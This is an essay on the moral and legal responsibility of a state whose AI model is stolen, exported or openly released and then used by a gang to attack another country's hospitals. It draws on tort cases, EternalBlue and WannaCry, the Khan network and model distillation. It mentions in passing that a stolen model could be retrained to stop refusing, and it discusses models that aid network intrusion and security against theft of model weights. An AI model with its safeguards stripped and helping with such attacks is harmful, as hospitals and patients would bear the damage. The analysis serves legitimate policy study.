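Bazargan-Forward avoids the dispute about causation by defining mediated harm without the word "cause" in the link between the two parties. Applied to A and B, his definition has three conditions:

- A does something that significantly raises the probability that B will voluntarily do something harmful.
- B would not have done it, and the harm would not have occurred, if A had not acted as it did.
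- A knows both of these things or is in a position to know them.

He thinks that when these conditions hold, A has a reason to restrain its conduct and is at least somewhat responsible for what B does, without B being any less responsible. The last condition excludes the factory that made the chips, which could not have known where they would end up, and a state that lost the weights despite taking every known precaution. The middle condition fails if B would have got an equally good model elsewhere. Bazargan-Forward sets this complication aside, but it matters most for open release.

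### Does a second person make the harm less likely?

One reason to blame A less than B is that A's conduct was less dangerous. Suppose A lets the company guard its weights so badly that B has a 30 per cent chance of stealing them. If B gets the model, there is a 50 per cent chance that it will use it to shut down the hospitals. A therefore creates a 15 per cent risk of a shutdown (0.3 × 0.5), while B creates a 50 per cent risk by stealing the model. A's risk is smaller than B's whenever the theft is less than certain.

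If this were the whole explanation, the second person's freedom would be irrelevant, since any uncertain event between A and the harm would lower the risk just as well. Kadish tests this with the example of a driver who takes a car with bald tyres and bad brakes over a mountain road in winter. The car skids and kills a hitchhiker. The death required a rainstorm, a drop in temperature that froze the rain, and a hitchhiker at the side of the road. The accident was less likely in advance because it depended on all three, but nobody blames the driver less for that reason.

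Bazargan-Forward adds a counterexample, credited to a referee, in which the first party's act is much riskier than the misuser's. In a version with stolen weights, A's carelessness is certain to let somebody take the model. The thief will probably be a skilled gang but may be B, here a group of amateurs.

| Who takes the model | Chance of this | Chance of harm if so | Risk by this route |
|---|---|---|---|
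| The skilled gang | 95% | 95% | 0.95 × 0.95 = 90.25% |
| B, the amateurs | 5% | 5% | 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.25% |
| Either | 100% | | 90.5% |

(Bazargan-Forward's article misprints the smaller product as 0.0025 per cent.) Suppose the amateurs take the model and bring down the hospitals. A's carelessness carried a risk of 90.5 per cent, and B's act a risk of only 5 per cent. If wrongness depended on risk alone, A's conduct would be about eighteen times as bad as B's. Few people would accept that, so something besides risk must make B's conduct worse.

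Probability is still relevant to A. A 15 per cent chance of closing a country's hospitals is a serious risk to impose on that country, and A must also weigh that risk when deciding whether racing is worth its dangers.

### What the misuser does to the enabler

Bazargan-Forward's own explanation is that the misuser wrongs two parties. He compares two cases of a careless employee. In Bulldozer 1, the employee leaves the keys in a bulldozer overnight, and a vandal takes it for a joyride and damages property. In Bulldozer 2, the employee forgets to lock the parking brake on a night when everyone expects a gale, and the wind pushes the bulldozer into the property. In both cases the employee owes compensation for damage he never wanted, but in Bulldozer 1 the vandal has wronged the employee as well as the property's owner.

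To see why, imagine that the employee remembers the keys and watches on a security camera as the vandal walks up to the bulldozer. Whether he will owe anyone anything now depends on her. If she drives off, she uses what he did for a purpose he rejects and makes him *accountable*, by which Bazargan-Forward means that others may impose burdens on him to prevent the damage or compensate for it. He can complain that she made him a contributor to the theft, but she has no similar complaint against him, because he only gave her the opportunity to steal.

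The result is similar in Race, where a woman borrows a car for an illegal street race and hits a pedestrian. The lender knew about the race but did not want anyone to get hurt. Bazargan-Forward would say that the driver wronged the lender as well as the pedestrian. He argues that someone can be a victim of a danger they could foresee. A woman who goes out for ice cream in a neighbourhood full of muggers is still wronged if they rob her, even if she knew that they probably would. The comparison is imperfect because lending a car for an illegal race, unlike going out for ice cream, is not innocent.

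Firearm Dump is a harder case for his view. A lazy man gets rid of his gun collection by throwing the guns out of his car window as he drives through a high-crime part of town. A criminal picks one up and commits a murder. Most of us would say the man has only himself to blame for whatever he now owes. Bazargan-Forward maintains that the murderer wronged the man too, but that the man has no standing to complain, because it would be grossly hypocritical for someone who cared so little about other people's safety to resent being held to account.

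On this view, B wronged A as well as C when it attacked the hospitals. A careful state could make this complaint, but not a racing state that had disregarded its own security advisers. The argument does not fully apply to states, because part of it relies on a person's interest in being inviolable, that is, in not being someone whom others may permissibly harm, and it is doubtful that a state has such an interest. A state does have an interest in not owing C 100 million dollars, which may be enough to support the argument.

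A's defenders could easily read too much into this argument. Bazargan-Forward argues that B's conduct is *worse* because B is an intervening agent, but he explicitly leaves open whether A's conduct is any *less bad* than if A had imposed the same risk without one. The vandal's second wrong does not reduce what the employee owes the owner of the damaged property. Bazargan-Forward also assumes, to keep the comparison fair, that neither party intends the harm. In this case B did intend it, and that is enough to explain why B is worse than A without his theory.

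### Full blame for someone else's act

Blomberg takes up the question that Bazargan-Forward leaves open, at least as it applies to people who want the harm to happen. He compares two cases with characters from the television series *The Wire*. In Lone Killer, Stringer wants Mouzone dead, aims a gun at him with an 80 per cent chance of killing him, and succeeds. In Testimony, Stringer knows that Mouzone murdered the person Omar loved, and that if Omar finds out, there is an 80 per cent chance that Omar will kill Mouzone. Stringer tells Omar the truth for that reason. Omar could resist the desire for revenge, but he freely decides to kill Mouzone and does so.

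According to Blomberg, Stringer can be fully blameworthy for the killing in both cases. Stringer directly controls only a movement of his own body, either of his finger or of his tongue and lips. What happens after that depends on the world. We hold him responsible for the death in Lone Killer because he intended and foresaw that his movement would cause it in roughly the way it did. The same is true in Testimony, where his movement causes the death through Omar.

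By "fully" Blomberg means that Stringer has no excuse and deserves blame in proportion to the wrong he intended and foresaw. On this view, Omar can be fully blameworthy too. Blomberg rejects the "pie model", in which the participants in a wrong divide a fixed amount of blame. In 1985 Michael Zimmerman had already denied that one person's responsibility shrinks merely because others are responsible too. If one person poisons a man's tea and another independently poisons his coffee, catching the second poisoner does not make the first half as guilty.

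Some philosophers object that Stringer had too little control over Omar. Fred Dretske and Marius Usher hold that responsible agents cause their results *robustly*, meaning that the results would still have followed in slightly different circumstances. Omar might have changed his mind if he had seen a police car outside Mouzone's house. Blomberg answers that some people are very predictable, and that even a fragile cause can be enough for responsibility. A murderer who kills with an absurdly complicated machine is responsible for the death, even if the slightest disturbance would have stopped the machine, because he intended the death and could foresee how it would come about.

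Blomberg concedes that the autonomy doctrine may still be good legal policy, because a court usually cannot know how much someone like Stringer foresaw. His argument also assumes that people can be to blame for results that were partly due to luck. Anyone who rejects that assumption will not blame Stringer for the death in either case, but will still see no difference between the two.

If A's intelligence service had secretly given B the model so that B would attack C, Blomberg's argument would make A fully blameworthy for the attack. But A did not want the attack, and Blomberg says that someone who recklessly or negligently brings about another's wrong is less than fully blameworthy for it. A is less blameworthy because of its own state of mind, not because B acted freely. A would also be less than fully blameworthy if it had recklessly let a dam burst and flood C's hospitals, with no intervening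 agent. The reduction is larger for a state that was merely inattentive than for one that knowingly took the risk.

### Whether a longer chain dilutes responsibility

Several people may come between A and the hospitals. A thief might copy the weights, a broker might sell them, and a programmer might retrain the model so that it stops refusing, all before B buys it. The philosopher Adam Hosein has proposed that a person's responsibility for a harm falls with each person who intervenes, and falls by more when the intervening person acts more freely. Hosein was trying to explain why, in war, enemy soldiers may not kill civilians who make weapons for an unjust cause. He did not claim that one intervening agent is enough to protect anybody from being killed. He accepts that someone who lends a gun to a man who has said he will commit murder may be killed if that is the only way to save the victim.

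Hosein's opponents reply with a case in which ten people find a small fire in a house and decide to feed it, knowing that the owner is trapped inside. In one version they stand in a line and pass logs to the person at the end, who throws them on the fire. In the other they stand in a circle and each throws logs on directly. His proposal implies that the person farthest from the fire in the line is much less responsible than the same person would be in the circle, and it is hard to believe that where people stand could matter that much.

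Hosein could answer that the ten are carrying out a shared plan, so each answers for all of it, whereas A and B have no shared plan. But full responsibility does not seem to require a shared plan. Suppose that under Nazi rule a man tells the authorities that his neighbours are hiding a Jewish woman, knowing that they will send her to a camp where she will be killed. A desk officer, his superiors, the men who raid the house and the guards on the train all act between his visit and her death. He does nothing with them beyond giving the information, and their number does not seem to lessen his responsibility at all.

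The better explanation of why distance often seems to matter is that people at the far end of a chain usually know less. A shop assistant who sells a gun that passes through many hands before a robbery could not have foreseen the robbery, unlike a friend who lends the robber a gun on the day. But a longer chain does not always make harm harder to foresee. B's attack may be more likely if B can buy the model from specialists in theft and retraining than if it has to do everything itself. A state that knows such a market exists cannot argue that the number of criminals in it made the attack unforeseeable.

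The two sides also disagree about when people may be killed, which is a more drastic matter than C's claim. Even if Hosein is right that distance makes it wrong to kill a munitions worker, someone equally distant from the damage to the hospitals could still owe something towards repairing them.

### Motivating a rival to build

In the cases so far, A has given B a means of doing harm. A contributes differently if its race to develop AI frightens a rival into building a comparable model, and B steals the rival's model instead. Bazargan-Forward distinguishes *enabling*, which supplies a means that the other person lacked, from *motivating*, which draws the other person's attention to a reason for acting. In this case A motivates the rival, and the rival enables B. Bazargan-Forward suspects that the difference matters morally but does not say how.

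The philosopher Joel Feinberg, criticizing Hart and Honoré, argued that one person can cause another's voluntary act, and he compared this to pulling a trigger. If a slight stimulus is enough to make someone act, her own character explains most of what she does, but if it takes a very strong one, the act is partly attributable to whoever supplied it. Du Bois-Pedain applies this to *Wallace*, in which a woman threw acid over her former lover. The attack left him in constant pain, and when doctors could offer no hope of improvement, he asked for euthanasia in Belgium, where it is legal. She thinks that his attacker caused his death, although he and his doctors chose it deliberately, because only something as terrible as his injuries could have driven him to it. The jury did not convict the woman of murder.

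By this test, A bears little responsibility for the rival's model if the rival was already eager to build one, and more if the rival would have stayed out of the race had A not promised to dominate it. Even Williams's autonomy doctrine would protect A less in the second situation, since it does not relieve someone whose own conduct intimidated or pressured the later agent. The rival's decision to build may also be a reasonable response to a real threat, whereas B's decision to attack hospitals is a crime however B got the model. So it is odd for A to treat the rival as a wrongdoer whose free choice takes the blame away from A. The rival is mainly at fault, however, for carelessness with its weights, unless it skimped on security because A had left it no time.

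A's contribution by this route will usually be smaller and harder to prove. Suppose racing raises the chance that the rival builds a comparable model from 60 to 80 per cent, and that the rival's model would carry the same 15 per cent risk to the hospitals as A's. Racing then adds 3 percentage points (0.2 × 0.15) to the risk. C would have great difficulty showing that the rival would not have built its model if A had not raced.

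### The three versions of the attack

The *theft* version is closest to Bulldozer 1. B freely chose to steal and to attack, and A agreed to neither. But poor security is wrong because of the danger of theft, so A cannot say that the company should have guarded its weights against thieves and also that a theft relieves everyone who failed to make sure it did. Courts have faced similar reasoning about burglars and squatters who get in through someone else's carelessness. If A took reasonable care, that is a good defence, and B's freedom adds little to it.

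In the *export* version, A's position depends on what its officials knew. If the trade ministry approved the sale despite having good reason to suspect B, it resembles the lender in Race, and B's later choice was what the ministry should have worried about. This version also differs from the bulldozer case because the exporter can still cut B off, whereas the employee at the security camera cannot stop the vandal, who makes the last choice. If the exporter sees the attack under way and does not cut B off, B is no longer the last party to make a free choice, and even a firm believer in the autonomy doctrine would have to ask why the company did nothing.

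The number of downloaders in *Open release* weakens what looks like A's best case for citing an intervening choice, which is that nobody in A had heard of B and any particular downloader is unlikely to attack a hospital. Suppose 1,000 downloaders are capable of such an attack and each independently has a 0.1 per cent chance of attempting it. The chance that at least one will try is 1 − 0.999^1000, or about 63 per cent. A could not have predicted that B would try, but it could have predicted that someone probably would. The man in Firearm Dump was in the same position when he threw his guns out of the window. He had nothing to gain except being rid of them, however, while a company that publishes a model also gives something useful to the 999 or so downloaders who never attack anyone.

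## Careless custody: capabilities taken by theft

In the theft version of the hospital case, state A neither gave gang B the model nor wanted B to have it. C complains that A let the company guard the weights badly. The complaint rests on the principle that another person's crime does not relieve a careless keeper of responsibility when the risk of that crime is what made the carelessness wrong. A burglary, for example, hardly excuses the person who left the door open, because people lock doors to keep burglars out.

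### An unlocked door and a burst water main

The English Court of Appeal applied this principle in *Stansbie v Troman* (1948). A decorator who was alone in a customer's house went out for wallpaper without locking the front door, and a thief walked in and took a diamond bracelet. Lord Justice Tucker held the decorator liable. Lord Sumner had said in *Weld-Blundell v Stephens* (1920) that even a person who is at fault is generally not responsible for an injury that a stranger deliberately does to someone else. Lord Justice Tucker did not think Lord Sumner meant this rule to cover someone whose negligence was a failure to guard against "the very thing that in fact happened".

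In *Lamb v Camden LBC* (1981), by contrast, the Court of Appeal refused to make a council pay nearly £30,000 for damage that squatters had done to a house. In 1973 contractors working on a sewer for the council broke a water main in a London street, and the water washed away soil from under Rosemary Lamb's house. Her tenant left while she was living in New York. Squatters then moved in twice, tore out the central heating and burned the panelling. The council admitted liability for its work on the sewer, and the subsidence alone cost over £50,000 to repair.

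The three judges gave different reasons. Lord Denning said it was Mrs Lamb's job to keep squatters out. He also thought that insurers should bear losses from theft, and that a court might now excuse a decorator "whose only fault was that he forgot to put the latch down". Lord Justice Oliver could not believe that a workman using a pick in 1973 should have foreseen squatters in 1974. He suggested that courts might sometimes require a likelihood "amounting almost to inevitability" before holding someone responsible for a stranger's free act. Lord Justice Watkins considered the squatting foreseeable but had an "instinctive feeling" that the damage was too remote.

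Oliver's standard would defeat C, because B's attack was never close to inevitable. But he made an exception for cases where the careless person's job was to prevent what the stranger did, and this exception fits the decorator. The two decisions are consistent because the acts were careless for different reasons. Workmen should be careful near water mains because escaping water damages houses, whether or not there are squatters. The decorator should have locked the door to keep thieves out, and a company should guard its weights for the same reason. The Court of Appeal has continued to reason this way despite Denning's doubts. In a later case reported in the Estates Gazette, it held a landlord liable for burglaries through a broken front door.

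### What the lock is for

Legal theorists say that the harm must be "within the risk", meaning that people answer only for the type of harm that their conduct made more likely. Tony Honoré's *Causation in the law*, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, gives the example of someone who wrongfully blocks a footpath, forcing a walker onto a more dangerous route beside a canal. If the walker falls in, the person who blocked the path is responsible. If a passer-by throws the walker in, responsibility depends on whether we treat being thrown in as a different risk from falling in.

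A's responsibility also depends on how we describe the risk. If the only reason to guard the weights is to protect the company's trade secrets, the theft is within the risk but the shutdown of the hospitals is not. In *Stansbie*, the decorator owed his duty to the householder who had hired him, whereas C never hired A and owned nothing that B stole. C is more like someone whom a burglar shoots with a gun taken from the house.

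Courts disagree about whether people who fail to secure dangerous things are liable for what thieves do with them. *Third Party Intervention in Tort* (1986) describes a Canadian case, *Holian*, in which a grain company left dangerous chemicals in an unlocked shed that children regularly passed. Four boys stole a canister, thinking it was a stink bomb, and left it in a man's car. He suffered phosgene poisoning, and the court held that the company had a special duty to store the chemical safely. In *Jupin v Kask* (2006), the highest court in Massachusetts allowed a claim against a homeowner to go ahead after someone she knew to be violent and unstable took a gun from her property and killed a person with it. Most American courts, however, have protected gun owners from liability for what thieves do with their guns. Goldberg and Zipursky (2009) criticize the Restatement (Third), an influential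 summary of American law, for largely replacing the question of whether someone who carelessly enables a wrong is responsible with the question of how to divide the damages. They argue that the case law does not support this.

*Holian* is the best guide to A's case, because the shed needed a lock to protect people who had nothing to do with the company. Liability can also arise from things that, unlike poison, are not dangerous in themselves, and A's defenders might put a general-purpose AI model in that group. *Third Party Intervention in Tort* describes a New Zealand driver who parked a bus on a hill outside his house, with a window that did not lock. A stranger released the handbrake, and the bus rolled into somebody's dining room. The driver was liable because he had left the bus where an intruder could easily make it dangerous. A model that can break into networks once somebody removes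 its safeguards is dangerous in much the same way.

Even Hart and Honoré, whose voluntary intervention principle is the best support for A's minister, make an exception for careless keepers. Lipton (1992) explains in *Causation Outside the Law* that, on their view, a later deliberate act does not cancel an earlier cause if the earlier act gave people an opportunity known to be "commonly exploited". Someone who leaves a car unlocked overnight in New York is therefore a cause of its loss. But they hold that a defendant who left a lift shaft open was not a cause of the plaintiff's injury when a boy posing as the lift operator invited the plaintiff to step in. Lipton doubts this verdict, since we might call the open shaft a cause of the injury even if we blamed only the boy.

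This test favours whoever first loses a new kind of thing. Until several advanced models have been stolen, A can argue that such theft is not common. A better test is whether spies and criminals commonly steal valuable secrets and use stolen hacking tools, and the history of EternalBlue leaves little doubt that they do.

### EternalBlue, WannaCry and NotPetya

The US National Security Agency (NSA) found a flaw in Microsoft Windows that let an intruder take over other computers on a network. It built a tool called EternalBlue to exploit the flaw, and did not tell Microsoft for more than five years. One former official called the intelligence the tool gathered "unreal", according to IBTimes UK's *Did the NSA know it was hacked?*. Techdirt's *NSA Was Concerned About Power Of Windows Exploit* (2017) quotes a Washington Post report that NSA staff marvelled at "the widespread havoc it could wreak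 if it ever got loose", and that some officials discussed telling Microsoft.

In August 2016 a group that called itself the Shadow Brokers began publishing the NSA's tools.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| August 2016 | The Shadow Brokers publish their first NSA tools |
| Early 2017 | The NSA warns Microsoft that someone may have stolen EternalBlue, but does not warn the public |
| 14 March 2017 | Microsoft issues a fix for the versions of Windows it still supports |
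| 14 April 2017 | The Shadow Brokers publish EternalBlue |
| 12 May 2017 | The WannaCry attack begins |
| 13 May 2017 | Microsoft issues fixes for older versions, including Windows XP |
| 27 June 2017 | The NotPetya attack begins |

WannaCry encrypted the files on a computer, demanded a ransom of $300 to $600, and used EternalBlue to spread to other machines. Within hours, the researcher Marcus Hutchins found a way to slow its spread sharply, but it still infected more than 300,000 computers in 150 countries, with Russia, Ukraine, India and Taiwan among the worst affected. In England it disrupted at least 81 of the 236 trusts that run National Health Service (NHS) hospitals and other services. Some hospitals turned patients away, and some ambulances were diverted. The attack cost the NHS an estimated £92 million. Estimates of worldwide losses ranged from hundreds of millions of dollars to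 $4 billion. By mid-June the attackers had collected about $130,000 in ransom. The American and British governments blamed North Korea, which denied responsibility.

NotPetya also looked like ransomware, but victims who paid could not get their files back. It started in Ukraine, through an update to a widely used accounting program, and spread to multinational companies such as the shipping line Maersk and the drug maker Merck. The White House put the damage at more than $10 billion. The United States and Britain blamed the Russian military, and Russia denied responsibility.

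WannaCry in Britain is very close to the theft version of the hospital case, except that the misuser was a state, and many people did blame the state that had developed the stolen tool. Fortune (2017) reported that Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, accused the American government of "stockpiling" flaws that it could not protect and compared the leak to the theft of Tomahawk missiles. Vladimir Putin also blamed American intelligence. Arun Mohan Sukumar argued in The Wire that the world's richest democracies would have condemned and punished Pakistan if terrorists had captured one of its nuclear weapons, whereas after WannaCry they issued a mild statement about cyber incidents. WannaCry did far less damage than a nuclear weapon would, but Sukumar is right that governments judge a state's carelessness with its weapons partly by which state it is.

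The usual defence of the NSA's secrecy is that knowing about undisclosed flaws helps a state gather intelligence and prepare for cyber conflict. *Ethical Implications of WannaCry* (Osamor, Odum and colleagues, 2025) sets out this case, though it faults the agency. Baram (2018), in *The Theft and Reuse of Advanced Offensive Cyber Weapons*, recommends that an agency that loses a tool immediately tell everyone who might suffer, and thinks the NSA did something like this. The NSA told Microsoft but not the hospitals. Other defenders, including Alex Abdo of Columbia University, thought Microsoft was using the NSA to distract attention from its own faulty product.

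### Building, hiding and failing to guard

Critics of the NSA combined three different complaints.

The weakest argument is that the NSA should not have *built* the tool. Microsoft had created the flaw that the tool exploited, and most states spy. Building EternalBlue did save the attackers the work of making their own tool, and Baram notes that using a stolen tool is cheaper than finding a new flaw. But if the NSA had kept the tool from being stolen, the victims of WannaCry would have had no grounds for complaint.

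Hiding the flaw exposed every Windows user to anyone who discovered it independently or stole the tool. The former NSA contractor Edward Snowden said that the WannaCry attack might not have happened if the agency had told Microsoft when it found the flaw rather than when it lost the tool. Microsoft had issued a patch for most users a month before the leak, so for them Osamor and colleagues are wrong that the lack of available patches made the leak more damaging. But an early warning would have given those users years to install the fix before WannaCry, instead of 59 days.

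The complaint closest to *Stansbie* is that the NSA failed to guard the tool, but nobody has publicly established how the Shadow Brokers got it. According to a Reuters report in Fortune (2016), investigators suspected that an NSA operative had carelessly left some of the agency's tools on a remote computer, where Russian hackers found them. That theory concerned the first batch of files, and the security expert Bruce Schneier (2017), in *Who is Publishing NSA and CIA Secrets, and Why?*, thought that the later ones came from inside the agency.

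A state can also lose control of a tool by using it. CyberScoop reported that a Chinese-linked group was using NSA-linked tools as early as March 2016, and that the security firm Symantec thought the group might have copied them after observing an NSA attack. An American general told the same outlet that "once you have used the tool, it's out there". If so, better security could not have protected EternalBlue completely, and the NSA knew this or should have known.

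This makes the decision to hide the flaw harder to defend. Suppose the agency had a 10 per cent chance of losing control of the tool in any year. Over five years, the chance of losing it at least once would be 1 − 0.9^5, or about 41 per cent. If a leak would cost other people 4 billion dollars, keeping the secret for five years would cost them about 1.6 billion in expectation. The agency would have to weigh that against whatever it learned by spying. The less confident a state is that it can keep such a tool secure, the sooner it should disclose the flaw. The NSA seems to have told Microsoft only when it could no longer keep the tool secret, after almost all of the risk had built up.

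### How far the unpatched victims share the blame

WannaCry mostly hit computers whose owners had not installed the March fix. The security company Kaspersky found that 98 per cent of the affected machines ran Windows 7, which Microsoft still supported, and fewer than one in a thousand ran Windows XP. Most affected organisations could therefore have protected themselves. Denning would probably have had little sympathy for them, since he faulted Mrs Lamb because her agents did little more than put up £10 worth of boards after the first squatters left.

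This argument has some merit, but a hospital cannot restart its scanners every time a software company issues an update, and some of its equipment may stop working after one. By not warning the public, the NSA also deprived hospitals of the best reason to update quickly. The agency could reply that a public warning would have alerted criminals too. That is a reasonable argument for staying quiet until the patch came out, but a weaker one afterwards, and it hardly applies once the Shadow Brokers had published the tool.

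A hospital's carelessness may reduce its own claim, but not that of a patient whose operation it cancelled, because the patient had no control over its computers. Some companies that NotPetya hit could also answer a charge of carelessness. The program also spread by using stolen passwords, so one unpatched computer could endanger patched ones on the same network.

C could do even less to protect itself from a stolen AI model. EternalBlue relied on one flaw, which Microsoft could fix with a single update, but a capable model can search for flaws that nobody has found yet, and C would have no patch for those.

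### A. Q. Khan and the long chain

WannaCry struck four weeks after the Shadow Brokers published EternalBlue, but the nuclear secrets that Abdul Qadeer Khan took from the Netherlands did their damage over decades. From 1972 Khan, a Pakistani metallurgist, worked for an Amsterdam engineering firm contracted to Urenco, a British, Dutch and German company that enriches uranium in centrifuges. Centrifuges can enrich uranium for power stations or for bombs. Khan saw secret designs in his job, and at the end of 1975 he returned to Pakistan knowing the designs and which companies supplied the parts. Pakistan tested nuclear weapons in 1998. In 2004 Khan confessed to passing nuclear technology to Iran, Libya and North Korea, though he later retracted this.

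By the time Libya bought centrifuge parts, Khan, the members of his network and the Libyan government had all made free choices. The judges in *Lamb* feared extending liability through this kind of chain. Oliver asked whether prison officers who let a man escape should answer for a crime he commits a fortnight later and 400 miles away. Libya's purchase came more than twenty years after the theft.

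Yet the main reason to guard centrifuge designs is to stop more countries from getting nuclear weapons. Pakistan's weapons were therefore the kind of harm the Dutch should have guarded against, even though Pakistan did not test them until more than two decades after Khan went home. It is harder to blame the Dutch for the sales to Libya, because in 1975 hardly anyone could have guessed that Khan would become an international dealer. But when harm takes years to follow a theft, the state that let the theft happen has more chances to prevent the harm. Ruud Lubbers, a former Dutch prime minister, said in 2005 that the authorities had wanted to arrest Khan in the 1970s but let him go because the CIA asked them to, so that it could watch him. If Lubbers was right, both governments knowingly risked other countries' safety, which is worse than carelessness.

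Nobody has used the resulting weapons, so the harm to third countries has mostly been the danger itself and the expense of guarding against it. It is much harder to claim compensation for that than for C's 100 million dollars of losses.

### Whether distillation is theft

A company can distil a rival's model without taking its weights, much as Khan did not need to take a centrifuge. In September 2026 the NSA, the FBI and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency jointly accused six Chinese companies of distilling American models on an industrial scale. *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026) names DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI. The agencies say that since at least late 2024 these companies have extracted billions of tokens, the small pieces of text that models process, from versions of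 Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok. They say Moonshot, for example, used a significant amount of data from Claude Fable 5 to train its Kimi K3 model. According to the agencies, distillation is the core of the companies' strategy and saves them time and money. They think the Chinese government was probably aware of the distillation, which is a weaker charge than ordering it.

Some details in the agencies' account are inconsistent. The agencies list GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 among the models that DeepSeek distilled between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3. But R1 came out in January 2025, GPT-5 in August and Sonnet 4.5 in September. DeepSeek may have used GPT-5 and Sonnet 4.5 for later versions of V3, but then the agencies have the period wrong. The error does not refute the general accusation, though it is a reason not to rely on the list to establish exactly which company took what.

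The accused companies could say that they paid for the answers through subscriptions and that the sellers still have everything they had before. They could add that American laboratories trained their own models on other people's writing, often without asking. The agencies call distillation "a legitimate and useful technique" in AI research, but they object that the companies evaded geographic restrictions and broke the sellers' terms of use.

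The word "theft" fits badly, at least in law. In *Oxford v Moss* (1979), an English court held that a student who obtained an exam paper in advance had not stolen the information in it, because confidential information is not property that a person can steal. By that reasoning, B did not steal the weights either if it only copied them, but C's hospitals would be no better off. The more useful question is what the seller agreed to. Someone who buys a cinema ticket and films the screen has paid to watch the film, not to copy it. If the agencies are right, the Chinese companies also hid who they were to get access. That is closer to fraud and breach of contract than to burglary, but it still wrongs the seller.

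For A, distillation lies between theft and export. The company chose to sell access and could have checked its customers more carefully, but it cannot take the capability back. The agencies now urge American companies to watch for suspicious accounts and share what they find, so a company that ignores the problem after September 2026 cannot claim that nobody warned it. If B later attacks the hospitals with a distilled model, A's share of responsibility should usually be smaller than if B had stolen the weights, because the distiller added its own computers, engineers and training, which makes its government a developing state too. A's share also depends heavily on whether the dangerous abilities came from the original model. The agencies' lists include coding, mathematics and customer service, and the agencies describe a threat to American technological leadership, not to hospitals in other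 countries.

### Whether the laboratories could stop a state thief

A rival that stole a model's weights would have the model itself, not the imperfect imitation that distillation produces. In 2024 the research institute RAND proposed five levels of security for weights. The lowest would stop amateurs, the middle one criminal gangs and many insiders, and the highest the top-priority operations of the most capable states. RAND expected the highest level to require further research and help from government security agencies. In 2025 Anthropic introduced stricter protections for its strongest models, aimed at most criminal groups but explicitly not at the most sophisticated state attackers. Brundage judged that year that the leading companies were far from ready for such attackers.

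Attackers have become more capable since then. A model that can break into AISI's hardest simulated network for $168 could also help a thief break into a laboratory. Defenders can use the same models to find weaknesses first, but that does not ensure that every employee is honest. Baram thought contractors with access to secrets were a major reason states could not reliably keep their hacking tools secure, and AI companies also depend on many people who need access to valuable systems.

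The history of EternalBlue suggests that C should worry about foreign intelligence services as well as gangs. A could argue that these services want the model for themselves and have little interest in closing hospitals, so a company that can stop criminals has done most of what it owes C. But if the American and British governments are right, states carried out the two most damaging attacks that used EternalBlue, and one of those attacks closed hospital departments in a country thousands of miles from the attacker. A state that steals a model may also guard it no better than A did.

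### "We were robbed too"

When a thief takes A's AI, A is a victim, and Bazargan-Forward's example of the vandal and the bulldozer helps to explain why the thief wronged A as well as C. But being a victim does not answer C's complaint against A. The grain company in *Holian* was also the victim of a theft, and it was still liable to the man who breathed the phosgene.

C's lawyers may go further and argue that a state accepts the risk of theft if it expects theft and builds models faster than it can secure them. But expecting a crime is not the same as accepting it. A shopkeeper who knows that some customers will steal has not given them permission, and nobody blames him for opening the shop. The shopkeeper, however, bears the loss himself. Most of the loss from a stolen model may fall on C, and A had no right to accept that risk for C.

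A does not have to wait for perfect security before it builds a model, but it does have to consider the remaining risk of theft when it decides how fast to proceed. A's best reply to C is that no security is perfect, so if C's standard is that nobody must ever steal a model, nobody may ever build one. Negligence law requires only reasonable care. But reasonable care includes deciding whether to own something in the first place. A zoo that cannot yet afford a strong enough cage should wait before it buys a tiger, even if it has built the best cage it can afford.

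In the earlier example, a 30 per cent chance of theft and a 50 per cent chance that the thief then attacks gave C a 15 per cent risk. Suppose that if A had waited a year for better security, the chance of theft would have fallen to 10 per cent. The risk to C would then have been 5 per cent (0.1 × 0.5), so A's haste accounts for 10 of the 15 percentage points. These numbers are invented, and even accurate ones could not prove that better security would have stopped B in particular. But if most of the risk came from A's choice about timing, A should not be able to dismiss all of it as unavoidable. A would still have some defence for the remaining 5 points, especially if it had warned C and helped it prepare.

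A still has responsibilities after a theft. The NSA could warn Microsoft alone because Microsoft could fix the flaw. If a model were stolen, A would have to warn many hospitals, software makers and foreign governments. Whether international law also requires those warnings is a separate question. A racing state has a motive to keep quiet, because announcing the theft would embarrass it and reveal its poor security to its rival. If A stays silent for that reason while C's hospitals still have time to disconnect their most important systems, A can no longer blame the thief for all the harm that follows.

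## Complicity: capabilities sold or licensed abroad

In the version of the hospital case where gang B paid for access to the model, state A cannot say that it never agreed to let B have it, as it could if B had stolen it. The company took B's money, A's trade ministry may have approved the order, and the model ran on the company's own servers while B used it against the hospitals in country C. C can therefore accuse A of carelessness and also of *complicity*, which means knowingly contributing to another's wrong.

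*On complicity and compromise* (Lepora and Goodin, 2017) defines an accomplice as someone who makes a secondary contribution to a wrong that somebody else commits. People who rob a bank together are all principals rather than accomplices, and each is fully responsible for the robbery. Someone who pardons the robbers years later may not be an accomplice either, because they may have contributed nothing to the robbery. A state that sells or licenses an AI system later used in an attack could be an accomplice in this sense even if it had no part in planning the attack, but philosophers disagree about what else complicity requires.

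### What makes someone an accomplice

Christopher Kutz bases complicity on intention. Under his principle, quoted by Pauer-Studer (2018) in *Complicity and Conditions of Agency*, I am accountable for a wrong in which I intentionally participate, "independently of the actual difference I make". If I buy the wine and you buy the cheese for a picnic, our shared plan explains both purchases. Kutz thinks a shared goal also links each member of a group to what the group does, even a member whose help was unnecessary.

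B and the company had no such shared goal, since B wanted to attack hospitals and the company wanted a fee. Kutz does count some reluctant contributors as complicit, such as an engineer who designs control modules for a large company and has reason to believe that some of them go into land mines. The engineer may be sceptical of the company's aims but keeps working with it. A support engineer who spent weeks helping B tune its attack would be in a similar position. A single sale to a stranger is more like the shop's part in the picnic.

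Pauer-Studer objects that people are good at describing their own work narrowly, and that Kutz relies too much on such descriptions being psychologically hard to sustain, since some people sustain them easily. She asks instead whether the description is coherent, given the practice the person works in. This is a good test for a trade ministry. An official who approves B's order and says he only processed a form has left out the purpose of export licences, which is to stop dangerous sales. Lawson (2013) would extend Kutz's principle to people who participate knowingly, whatever they intend, though a sale would still have to count as participation.

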